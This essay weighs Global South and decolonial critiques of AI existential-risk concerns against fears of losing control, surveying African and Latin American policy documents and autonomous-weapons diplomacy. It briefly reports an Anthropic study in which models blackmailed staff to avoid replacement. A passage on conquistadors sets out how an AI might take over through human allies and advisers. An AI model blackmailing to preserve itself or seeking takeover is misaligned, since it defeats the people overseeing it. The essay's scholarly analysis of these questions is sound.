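Singh and Vale start from the usual idea of existential risk but think researchers look for it in too few places. The damage a hazard does depends on how exposed people are and how well they can cope. Singh and Vale take this reasoning from Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who study how slow and indirect causes could add up to an existential disaster without any single decisive event. An AI system that is a nuisance in Edinburgh could be ruinous in a country with no unemployment benefit and a weak regulator. Unequal vulnerability, much of it left over from colonial rule, therefore partly determines which risks are existential.

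Their military example is autonomous weapons, which they say the North mostly uses against people in the South. They cite American and Israeli strikes in the Middle East, North Africa and the Horn of Africa, and a UN report on Libya, where forces used weapons with a "fire, forget and find" capability against retreating troops and supply convoys. The Libyan weapons may have picked targets on their own. Many of the other strikes came from drones flown by remote control, so those strikes are better evidence of who suffers from new weapons than of machines acting alone. The drone at the centre of the Libyan case was Turkish, which doesn't fit neatly into a division between North and South.

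The economic example is offshored work. If automation makes it cheaper for companies to bring jobs home, countries that depend on those jobs may have no safety net for the people who lose them. Singh and Vale quote a press report that call centres used chatbots less than 10% of the time before the pandemic and almost 25% by early 2021. These figures measure chatbot use, not job losses or the deaths that might follow from them. Singh and Vale also argue that AI will increase mining and electronic waste, and that the South will suffer most because it supplies minerals, receives the North's waste and has weaker environmental agencies.

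None of these harms would end humanity, so on the usual definition none is an existential risk. Singh and Vale's best answer draws on Bostrom's own list of existential disasters, which includes "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a dismal and irremediable form. They argue that this category should include a future in which people escape a hostile superintelligence but ecosystems collapse and vulnerable populations live in misery. This is a fair use of the category, but it depends on the damage being irremediable. The loss of a species or the drowning of an island meets that condition, but unemployment among call-centre workers does not, because a government can set up unemployment insurance for them.

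Singh and Vale also suggest why these harms get less notice. They borrow the researcher Karin Kuhlemann's idea that some risks are "sexy" because they are easy to picture, arrive suddenly, involve technology and belong to an obvious academic field. Electronic waste in a Delhi suburb has none of these features.

### False, or ranked too high

Even if all of this is true, people could still lose control of advanced AI, and Singh and Vale do not deny that. Their claim that present and near-future risks to the South "merit greater concern" is about how to rank risks, so someone could agree with it and still give loss of control a substantial probability.

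People who worry most about catastrophe often claim that some harms matter more than others, too. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, quotes two examples. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, answered a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance by saying that once we are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called machines smarter than people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Tegmark's reasoning goes too far, since it would justify ignoring every problem smaller than extinction, however unlikely extinction was, whereas Hinton at least compares the threats.

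The comparison depends on whether people who might live in the future are counted. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru recalls someone telling her that even a minuscule chance of extinction by AI should take priority over everything else, because so many people might live in the future. Suppose the chance is one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, fewer than malaria causes in a week. Including ten quadrillion possible future people raises the expected toll to about ten billion.

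A critic who refuses to count people who may never exist can consistently rank a tiny risk of catastrophe below malaria. But if the chance that everyone dies is 1%, the expected death toll among people already alive is 80 million, many of them in the South, so excluding possible people no longer justifies the low ranking. To show that loss of control is ranked too high, critics need some estimate of how likely it is and how far funding could reduce the risk, and Singh and Vale give neither.

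Their essay combines four complaints that need different evidence. They object that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from colonial harm, lets wealthy institutions set the agenda, presents corporate choices as technology moving beyond human control, and offers a colonial picture of the future.

### Attention and the rising sea

Ben Kereopa-Yorke made the complaint about attention more angrily than Singh and Vale in *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), a webinar that the American think tank Brookings held with speakers from five regions. Kereopa-Yorke, a master's student at the University of New South Wales and a descendant of the Ngāpuhi, a Māori people of northern New Zealand, represented Oceania. Kereopa-Yorke said the AI safety movement had failed, "not because its goals aren't important" but because it had become a kind of theology that ignored present harms. As the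 sea rises around Pacific nations, Tuvalu is working to preserve its culture in case it loses its territory. Data centres use as much energy as 50,000 homes and up to 6% of a district's water.

The energy figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers one data centre or all those in a region, and data centres produce only a small part of the emissions that raise sea levels. The water figure would be worrying in any dry district. But firms build data centres to sell AI services, and they would keep building them even if talk of superintelligence stopped. Talk of catastrophe is at fault only if it stops people from acting on the water shortage.

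Silva and Oduro provide some evidence on whether safety research crowds out ethics research. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Ethics papers, which cover harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed between 5% and 7%, while their number rose from 318 to 1,213. Papers focused on race also kept a steady share of ethics research. Safety seems to have gained its share mostly from machine learning research on other topics, not from ethics.

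The one exception that helps the critics is the seven general conferences on machine learning and language, where most researchers publish. Ethics papers' share there fell to 4.2% in 2025, and safety overtook ethics by a wide margin. Safety work may have displaced ethics work, or ethics research may just have grown more slowly than the rapidly expanding field. Counting papers is a crude way to measure attention because it leaves out newspapers, donors and how ministers spend their time. Experiments on readers' attention test the critics' complaint more directly.

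The best reply to this form of the argument is that attention is not fixed, and a person who starts worrying about AI agents may well become more interested in who runs the data centre. This reply is less persuasive about money, since a foundation cannot give the same money to two projects.

### Who decides what counts as safety

Wealthy institutions could set a bad agenda even if total attention kept growing. Silva and Oduro find evidence of this in frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies promise to add safeguards once a model develops certain dangerous capabilities. Companies write them internally, without public deliberation. The frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no threshold at which racial discrimination would oblige the company to act. The two exceptions are Nvidia's framework, which sends "unlawful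 discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

Research follows a similar pattern. Of the 2,182 safety papers in the study, eight mention race and none names a Black community. Only 11% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The study's definitions explain part of this gap, because they put most work on social bias under ethics. Silva and Oduro therefore also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers focused on race, and found three that describe racial harm in the language of safety. Even studies showing that toxicity filters wrongly penalise speakers of African American English count as ethics papers, although the filters are a safety measure.

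Another of their results fits the critics' account poorly. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Almost three-quarters are about understanding a model's internal workings, attacking it to find faults, or training it to behave as intended, and much of this work also makes a chatbot easier to sell. Commercial usefulness explains the agenda at these conferences at least as well as fear of catastrophe does, though people worried about catastrophe often publish elsewhere.

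Gebru describes the influence of money from her own experience. She says that more than ten years before the Truthdig event, many AI researchers laughed at Elon Musk's warnings, and she could avoid people who shared his concerns. Those people later came to dominate funding. Her example is Anthropic, an AI company that received hundreds of millions of dollars from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good with limited resources. She now feels that these people are "actually preventing me from doing my job".

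Shamira Ahmed, a policy fellow at the European University Institute in Florence who writes about South Africa, makes a broader complaint in *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance*. Ahmed objects that Western experts export their own rules as "golden standards" and that privileged South Africans present themselves abroad as the voice of Africa. Ahmed does not mention AI catastrophe there, so the article supports the claim about who sets agendas but does not settle what should be on them.

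The same caution applies to better-known critics. Silva and Oduro cite Abeba Birhane for a criticism of AI ethics, a field that she and her co-authors argue inherited from Western philosophy a habit of treating ethical problems as speculative questions with universal answers. One could criticise talk about superintelligence in a similar way, but this evidence doesn't show that Birhane does. Paola Ricaurte's defence of other ways of knowing and Rachel Adams's account of AI as empire don't commit them to the distraction argument either. People who think that foreign firms are colonising Africa or Latin America can hold any view about whether those firms will keep control of their AI systems.

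The natural remedy for a narrow agenda is to let more people set it, and some of them will want to keep frontier risks on it. At the Brookings webinar, Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, who represented Africa, defined AI safety as preventing societal harm from frontier systems, including present risks that could grow. Jam Kraprayoon wanted the United States, Britain and the European Union to work with Southeast Asia on AI-assisted cybercrime, because scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia already involve hundreds of thousands of people. Maia Levy Daniel said that Spanish has no perfect translation for "AI safety". A more representative agenda might be much broader than the present one and still include loss of control.

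### Corporate choices and runaway machines

Singh and Vale object to writers who present AI as "progressing outside of human control", when people seeking profit are deciding to build it. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a similar charge in a 2024 paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises the paper as arguing that the movement to build AGI uses the language of safety "to evade accountability".

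*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary by the human rights consultant Anuja Jaiswal, describes two ways this could work. A company can describe its system as human-like, so that the machine seems responsible for what the company did. It can also call itself a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products and gathers power. Salvaggio's point about blame would apply if the health ministry's AI agent cancelled the drug orders and the foreign firm announced that its model had unexpectedly "decided" to economise.

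But "nobody can stop AI development" and "nobody can stop this agent" are different claims. The critics have a good case against the first, because governments and companies can choose what to build. The second is about what a particular machine can do and what it has access to, and it can be true *because* of corporate choices. An engineer who says it's too late to stop a dam from bursting isn't excusing the company that built it. Companies have a history of self-serving warnings, but that doesn't settle what an agent can do, especially now that AI agents from one company have breached another's systems.

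Gebru and Torres themselves come close to predicting that control will fail. In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific use but cannot properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. For example, developers can count the tumours missed by a program that reads mammograms, but they cannot list everything that an agent meant to do anything might do wrong, so they cannot know when they have tested it enough.

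A company could reasonably reply that it only needs to test for abilities that would be disastrous, such as evading monitors. But Silva and Oduro found just 11 conference papers mainly about evaluating dangerous capabilities, and a test can only find abilities that somebody thought to look for. Gebru and Torres want companies to build narrower systems instead, a proposal that someone worried about superintelligence could also support as written.

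### A future drawn from the colonial past

Singh and Vale distrust even the idea of what humanity stands to lose. Bostrom counts as a loss anything that prevents humanity from reaching technological maturity, which he imagines partly as the ability to colonise other planets. Singh and Vale read this as the loss of a chance to keep accumulating capital. They are right that one need not share Bostrom's ambitions, but people who reject them still have reason to object to extinction, which would also kill everyone in Nairobi and Dhaka.

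Gebru and Torres trace these ambitions to eugenics. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Early eugenicists, following Francis Galton, wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Some of them developed transhumanism, whose followers hope to go further and create a superior kind of being. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' prejudices persist in these movements, and cite an obsession with IQ among their members and support for Charles Murray, an American writer known for claims about race and intelligence.

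Torres, a former longtermist, says that people who want to build AGI quickly and people who fear it will kill everyone mostly share the same techno-utopian hopes for digital minds, space settlement and perhaps immortality. They differ over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Silva and Oduro connect this to colonialism through the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the West took one type of person, the white bourgeois man, to represent all humanity. On their reading, the "us" in AI safety's accounts of catastrophe still refers to this type of person.

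Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It may help show who knows whom and who pays, but it is less useful for predicting what people want, because it groups those who would like to stop AGI with those racing to build it. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI don't hold these beliefs. Even if the beliefs had shameful origins, that would not show whether a machine could evade shutdown.

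Syed Mustafa Ali of the Open University in England makes the most ambitious version of this argument. *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (Ali, 2024) extends his earlier work on "White Crisis", the anxiety that spreads when other people challenge white dominance. Ali uses "the world" to mean the racial hierarchy that Europeans began to build after 1492, so fear of the end of the world may partly be fear of losing that hierarchy. He finds a precedent in Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who cast the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist. Columbus later shared Joachim's expectations about the end times and hoped to liberate Jerusalem.

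Ali then suggests that transhumanism redraws the hierarchy once colonised peoples win recognition as human. Europeans, who once ranked themselves as human and others as subhuman, can now rank themselves as transhuman and others as merely human. He argues that White Crisis contributes to transhumanism but does not wholly cause it, and he says only that existential risk may be a rhetorical strategy.

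Ali comes closer than Singh and Vale to calling the risk false. He refers to a "purported" existential risk and thinks the plausibility of an AI apocalypse should be judged politically, not scientifically. This is the weakest part of his argument. Politics may explain why magazines and donors take up one danger and ignore another, but it takes an engineer with access to the logs to determine whether an agent has copied itself to another server. Part of his evidence is also dated. He mentions a 2017 photograph in *Wired* of six guardians of the Earth, all white Europeans, but in 2026 some of the warnings about losing control come from the UN panel that Maria Ressa co-chairs.

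Someone who distrusts Silicon Valley's ideology can also fear AI. *AI, Silicon Valley Ideologies And The Meaning Of Humanity*, an article in the Pakistani outlet The Friday Times, urges readers to learn what leading technologists believe. It also lists AI, alongside climate change and nuclear war, among potentially extinction-level crises.

Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury published a wider attack on "white apocalyptic visions" in 2020. They argue that writers who treat the end of the world as a shared fate hide that some people will suffer much sooner and more severely. Their most disputed example is the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed that humanity might survive a global catastrophe by stocking underground refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Mitchell and Chaudhury wrote that he "quite literally suggests" imprisoning and enslaving people of colour so that whiteness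 could regenerate.

Hanson, in *Bizarre Accusations*, replies that he meant to hire these people, as a hiker might hire a guide. He adds that he did not much care about their race, and asks how repopulating the Earth with people of colour would promote whiteness. He is right about what he wrote, since nothing in the quoted passage proposes force. But the passage does deserve criticism, and Mitchell and Chaudhury would have made a much better case by pointing out that Hanson writes of stocking a refuge with people "together with the tools they find useful", and gives no thought to what those people might want from the new world, except that it should return through farming to industry.

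People with little power also have a long tradition of apocalyptic thinking. *Apocalypse from Below*, an article in political theory, counts Mitchell and Chaudhury among the critics who think apocalyptic politics leads to authoritarian and discriminatory policies, and notes that other theorists have recently tried to reclaim the apocalypse. Kereopa-Yorke's speech, with its rising waters and last animals calling for mates that will never answer, is itself apocalyptic. If that is a legitimate way to talk about the Pacific, sounding like the Book of Revelation is not enough reason to dismiss a warning about AI.

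### Cortés and Pizarro as precedents

Some people who fear an AI takeover argue from colonial history. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a post for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, about how small European forces conquered vast territories. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and within two years he had defeated an empire of several million. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, against enemies who sometimes had more guns than he did.

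Kokotajlo concludes that a small group can sometimes win with only slightly better technology and cunning, even if it knows little about the territory and its members constantly quarrel. An AI system might therefore not need godlike powers to take over. He warns that he is not a historian, that the cases prove nothing about AI, and that by "successful" he means only that the conquerors achieved their goals.

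Readers objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived, and Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine against malaria. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage, and that Afonso had no help from disease. The Afonso example is weaker than it looks, because he took ports and left the empires inland in place. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that he had since read history books and that his overall opinion had not changed.

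The critics could take Kokotajlo's comparison as confirmation. He uses Spaniards ruling Mexico to picture machines ruling people, and he gives far more space to how the conquerors won than to what happened to the people they conquered. The comparison also lets everyone imagine themselves as the Aztecs, including citizens of the countries that did the conquering and employees of firms that now pay people in Nairobi a few dollars an hour to label data.

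Yet if the comparison holds, it undermines the claim that AI takeover is a fantasy remote from colonial experience. The peoples of Mexico and Peru had good reason to fear small groups of strangers who were helpful at first. The details of the conquests also resemble what the literature on digital colonialism describes. Cortés won with between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with them. Pizarro governed through a captive emperor and then through puppet rulers. Kokotajlo imagines an AI takeover happening in the same way, with "humans-with-AI-advisers" defeating other humans until the advisers are the real rulers. Quinn Slobodian's complaint that theorists of data colonialism neglect local intermediaries would apply here too, since a government official who cannot work without a foreign AI agent is partway to becoming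 such an intermediary.

The precedents help show whether a weaker-looking party could take over, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an AI system would try. Cortés wanted to conquer the Aztec empire before he knew much about it. Whether a future AI system would want anything comparable is a question about training and misalignment.

However, the critics may know more about what takeover is like than the people they criticise. Kereopa-Yorke said that Indigenous peoples, having survived colonisation, understand what it means to live on one technological plane and then meet "a radically different one", but that nobody asks for their worldview. Kokotajlo's original post supports this, because it relies on Wikipedia for all three conquests and attributes the outcome mainly to the conquerors' skill. A historian from Tlaxcala, the city that sheltered Cortés and joined his war, might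 better explain why the alliance seemed sensible at the time.

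## Where loss of control goes unmentioned, and the exception of weapons

A scholar of digital colonialism who never mentions losing control of AI may think the danger is imaginary, or may have been writing about a different subject, such as lithium. The omission alone does not show which, so it is evidence that the scholar rejects concern about advanced AI only under fairly strict conditions.

A text's failure to mention loss of control is informative only under three conditions. First, someone must have read the whole text, because an excerpt cannot show that the topic is absent. Second, the text must date from a time when the question was widely discussed. Specialists had argued about runaway machines for decades, but most policy writers encountered the question only with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the Bletchley summit a year later. Third, the text must cover the risks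 of AI fairly broadly. An article about software in South African schools has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. Even when all three conditions are met, the omission shows only what the author chose to write about, which may differ from what the author believes.

### What "control" refers to in eight texts

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) meets these conditions unusually well. The white paper covers Africa's AI risks from deepfakes to electronic waste, lists "data-colonial dependency" among them, and appeared well over a year after the Bletchley summit. Rachel Adams is one of its 25 authors, most of whom work at African institutions. The table compares it with seven other texts on dependence. "Unknown" means no complete reading supports a yes or a no.

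| Text | Date | What "control" refers to | Does misaligned AI appear? | What an omission would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ávila, *Digital Sovereignty or Digital Colonialism* | 2018 | Suppliers' power to disrupt public services remotely | Unknown | Little (early) |
| Kwet, *Digital colonialism* | 2019 | Foreign ownership of software, hardware and networks | Unknown | Little (early) |
| Couldry and Mejias, *Making data colonialism liveable* | 2019 | Firms' power over personal data | Unknown | Little (early, and about data) |
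| Birhane, *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* | 2020 | Corporations' power over African digital services | Unknown | Little (early) |
| Mohamed and colleagues, *Decolonial AI* | 2020 | Communities' power to contest what AI systems do to them | Unknown | Something (two authors worked at DeepMind) |
| Salami, *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism* | 2024 | African states' authority over data and data centres | Unknown | A fair amount |
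| Segun and colleagues | 2025 | Africa's command of its own infrastructure; armed groups' capture of AI weapons | Yes, in footnotes | Not applicable |
| Moloto, *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* | 2026 | Foreign vendors' hold on cloud services | Unknown | Little (about ownership) |

In every row the contest is between groups of people, usually a foreign firm and a government or community. This is expected in a literature on colonialism, and it doesn't show what these writers think about a contest between people and an AI system. Even if every "unknown" turned out to be a "no", most of the older texts would still be weak evidence on that question. *Decolonial AI* is a partial exception, because some of its authors' colleagues at DeepMind were already studying misalignment in 2020. A confirmed "no" would matter most for Salami's article, since she wrote about AI in general after concern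 about losing control of it had reached governments.

### Hijacked weapons under the heading "loss of control"

The white paper follows the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* in dividing risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. That edition classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability and bias. Segun and colleagues keep unreliability and bias under malfunction, but the words "loss of control" appear under malicious use, in a heading that also names militarisation and abuse.

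The passage below that heading is about people using AI in armed conflict. Extremists have raided military bases in Nigeria and Mali, which raises the fear that they could hijack AI-enabled weapons. Private military contractors such as the Wagner Group use AI systems without oversight. Groups such as Boko Haram could use open-source AI tools for propaganda or to hide their identities. The drones that governments use against such groups may kill civilians, with nobody clearly accountable. In a hijacking, soldiers would lose control of the weapons to extremists, but the passage doesn't describe any AI system resisting its operators.

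The paper uses the phrase "loss of control", but not to refer to misaligned AI. Its pages on malfunctions don't discuss misalignment either, though two footnotes show that the authors know of the problem. One defines alignment and mentions "deceptive optimisation" as something to avert. The other cites *Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic study in which AI models in simulated offices sometimes blackmailed staff to avoid being replaced, but only to support a remark that language models are unlikely to become reliable under their present design.

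The authors also include existential risks in their definition of AI safety, and they want an African AI Safety Institute with enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. So they knew about loss of control, and nothing in the paper suggests that they think it is a fantasy, but they gave most of their space to other subjects. For example, their proposed early-warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages, would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation.

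The paper reports that only 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on AI "safety, accuracy or reliability". The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries, whose researchers looked for government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state groups. A country counted as active if they found evidence of any one of these, and only Kenya had all three.

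The figure supports the claim that most African states had done little about reliable AI by late 2023, but it doesn't show how many had thought about losing control of AI. The category is so broad that work on making a crop-disease app more accurate could count towards it, and a government worried only about runaway AI would look the same as one worried about faulty apps. The researchers also collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, so they stopped in the month of the Bletchley summit and missed the policy framework that South Africa published in 2024.

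Kenya's Digital Masterplan comes closer to addressing loss of control. According to Segun and colleagues' summary, it calls for assurance, before AI systems come into wide use, that they will operate in a controlled and well-understood way. This requirement concerns the systems themselves, whoever owns them, but it is only a few words in a general digital plan and falls well short of a policy.

### African governments' strategies and speeches

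National AI strategies are in some ways better evidence than scholarly articles, because they are supposed to cover the whole subject. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined the published strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the Union issued from 2023 to 2026. They considered classifying the documents with software but judged the collection too small and varied, so they read each document in full and coded it by hand.

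They rated each strategy's tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and the depth of its implementation plans. They also divided safety into "proximate" and "structural" safety. Proximate safety covers near-term risks from existing systems, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime. Structural safety covers slower and more diffuse risks, including concentrated power, weaker democratic accountability and oversight, and the possibility that advanced systems will pursue goals that conflict with human welfare.

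All 14 strategies scored high on development, but their safety ratings varied much more. Nigeria's and Morocco's were high, while those of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania were low. Leaders' statements did not always match their countries' strategies. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium to high on safety, but its leaders' statements rated low. The essay opens with a remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Governments that discussed risk focused overwhelmingly on proximate risks and paid little attention to structural ones, although Iluobe and Selvan say Morocco has gone further than any other African country in stressing the dangers of advanced AI.

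It is impossible to tell how much of this concerns loss of control, because the structural category includes both misaligned AI systems and dependence on foreign technology. Kenya's strategy, for example, names data colonialism, job losses and the power of platforms as problems for government. Iluobe and Selvan mention this when illustrating attention to proximate risks, but by their own definitions, dependence and concentrated corporate power are structural. Kenya could therefore count as a government that takes the structural risk of colonialism very seriously but perhaps has nothing to say about misaligned AI.

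Their conclusion also goes further than their findings. They find "little attention" to structural risks, but by the end this has seemingly become "no attention at all", which does not fit Morocco. They report no check on whether an independent second reader would have given the same ratings. They left out some statements because of language and translation problems, and chose occasions where AI was the main subject. They thank attendees at an effective altruism conference in London for inspiring further thoughts, and want African governments to do more about structural risk. Someone who cared mostly about land and labour might have drawn the categories differently, though none of this makes the coding wrong.

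Their broad pattern is probably still right. A government that was very worried about AI systems escaping control would probably mention it somewhere in a strategy and several speeches, and hand coding would probably catch it. They also point out that most African states have no published strategy, so the countries that do are the continent's most engaged.

### Latin American bills and the word "safety"

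Maia Levy Daniel, of the University of San Andrés in Argentina, said at the Brookings webinar that Latin America has no clear definition of AI safety. The lack of an exact Spanish equivalent probably makes the term harder to define. The obvious translation, *seguridad*, also means security, so *seguridad de la IA* could just as well describe protecting a model from hackers.

Levy Daniel (2025), in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, reviews bills from across the region and finds most of them vague. Where they contain safety requirements, these usually cover documentation, transparency, public registers and impact assessments. Brazil's bill, which its Senate passed after three years of discussion, is much more detailed than the others. Peru's 2023 law, the first in the region, states good intentions but includes no measures to achieve them. One Costa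 Rican bill, written entirely by ChatGPT, requires developers to mitigate bias but gives almost no detail on how. Legislatures have been slow to make progress, and Chile's bill was still before Congress in June 2026, according to Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*.

Most of these bills borrow from the European Union's AI Act, especially its practice of sorting systems into levels of risk. The Act mentions loss of control in a recital about general-purpose models, which refers to control and alignment with human intent. A legislator who copied the risk levels but left out the rules for general-purpose models would drop that passage without deciding to, which may explain why these bills don't mention loss of control.

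The bills do include human oversight, which is closely related to control. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative Table* (2025) lists human collaboration and oversight among the guiding principles of an Argentine bill, and Levy Daniel names human oversight as one of the region's current concerns. Oversight usually means that a person can review and overturn a system's decision, such as refusing a loan. It assumes that the person's instructions will work. Someone worried about misalignment would ask what happens when they don't, and a legislator who already insists on human oversight might not find the question strange.

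### Explanations for the omission

Iluobe and Selvan's safety ratings do not follow income, which counts against poverty as the explanation. The strategies of Ethiopia and Rwanda, two of the poorest countries in the sample, rate higher on safety than those of Egypt and South Africa. Iluobe and Selvan do quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who has said that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people lack electricity.

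Grace Chege told the Brookings audience that Africa lacks computing power, reliable electricity and funding for AI safety work. These shortages are enough to explain why the continent has no safety institute. They are a weaker explanation for why a strategy doesn't mention loss of control, because adding a sentence costs nothing, although a civil servant who would know to add it may be expensive to train and easy for a technology company to hire.

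The visible victims of other AI harms better explain why loss of control goes unmentioned. Disinformation and biased algorithms fit existing laws, and they hurt identifiable people who complain. Politicians are sometimes victims themselves. During Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips helped to inflame ethnic tension, and OpenAI later banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to try to influence an election in Ghana. Latin American legislators seem to respond to the same pressure. Da Silva and Garcia's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Latin America* classified 124 bills from ten countries and found that protections for children and women predominated, with many criminal provisions. Voters in Lima and Lusaka have not yet demanded inquiries into AI agents copying themselves to other servers. If this explanation is right, a serious incident in the region would change the strategies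 faster than further reports would.

Governments also fear missing the benefits. Jam Kraprayoon, who studies AI and national security, said at Brookings that the Southeast Asian policymakers he had met worried most about being left behind in a gold rush. LaForge, an analyst at the American think tank New America, calls this "missed use" in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (2024). LaForge writes that countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about misuse, including loss of human control, while developing countries worry more about missing out on AI's benefits in farming, health and education.

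LaForge cites no survey for this explanation, but the uniformly high development ratings in the African strategies are consistent with it. Because those ratings hardly vary, however, enthusiasm for development can't account for the difference between Morocco and Senegal. It also doesn't explain why a government eager for investment will write about biased algorithms and leave out misaligned ones. Fear of missing out probably leads governments to write less about all risks, and whether a risk has visible victims then helps determine whether they include it.

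Vocabulary affects how people understand the subject more than whether they raise it. Kraprayoon found that "safety" in Southeast Asia often refers to older concerns such as protecting children online. Craig Ramlal, of the University of the West Indies, said that safety for the Caribbean would mean being able to "take control of our AI future", by which he meant data sovereignty, local talent and AI that needs less computing power. But translation cannot be the main obstacle, because Zambia and Uganda conduct government business in English and Iluobe and Selvan still rate statements by both countries' leaders low on safety.

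Exclusion from discussions of frontier AI is a harder explanation to test. LaForge reports a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023, only 7% of which came from Latin America and Africa. Kenya was the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes when Segun and colleagues wrote. It also did best on their index, which fits the idea that officials write about what they hear in meetings. But Kenya may have joined because it was already interested, and its strategy is still notable mainly for what it says about data colonialism and platform power. Taking part in these discussions seems to help, but it doesn't seem to change a government's priorities very much.

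### Governments that demand human control of weapons

Many of the same governments are outspoken about human control when the AI system is a weapon. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and adopted the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and for meaningful human control. Members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) also called for a treaty in a declaration adopted in Trinidad and Tobago that September. West African states followed in April 2024 with the Freetown Communiqué, adopted in Sierra Leone.

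Meaningful human control requires people to keep real judgement over what a system does. For a weapon, this would normally mean that a person understands how it selects targets, limits where and how long it operates, and can call it off. This requirement only partly overlaps with worries about losing control of AI. A drone that finds and kills exactly the people its commander wanted dead could still violate it if no human judged the particular attack. Conversely, an AI agent that escaped from a hospital's computers would be out of control without being a weapon.

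The declarations cast doubt on some explanations for why governments don't mention loss of control elsewhere. Sierra Leone is much poorer than Egypt, yet it hosted a conference on autonomous weapons. Spanish-speaking diplomats had no trouble using the phrase *control humano significativo*. Weapons differ from frontier AI mainly in having visible victims and an established UN forum where most of these states have a vote.

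Drones have already been used against people in several African conflicts. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, classify the Turkish drone in the Libyan case as fully autonomous, and describe how both sides in Sudan's civil war have used drones against each other and against civilians. They add that semi-autonomous weapons are still more common, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which Ethiopia used in Tigray and Mali used against separatists in Kidal. A government can therefore want human control over weapons in general while buying semi-autonomous ones for itself.

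Tombe, a scholar at Georgetown University, and Kilungu, of Daystar University in Kenya, also report that African policymakers are seriously concerned about autonomous weapons but debate them largely "behind closed doors". Someone who counted only public speeches would therefore underestimate how much these officials worry. They may also worry privately about misaligned AI, but we can't tell from their published strategies. Tombe and Kilungu want the African Union to take part in the UN talks so that more of the concern becomes public.

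### The UN votes and the talks in Geneva

Support at the United Nations has been broad but not unanimous. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. India, Belarus, Mali and Russia voted against it. India argued that the subject belonged in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members have discussed autonomous weapons for years. India abstained when a second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3. In October 2026 a further resolution won the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

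India's votes show that the Global South has no single position on human control. India has produced some of the angriest recent writing on digital colonialism, but it is also a large military power with reasons to keep its options open. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 supports wider access to computing power, but that does not show whether it also covers human control, so under the table's rule the declaration's position counts as unknown.

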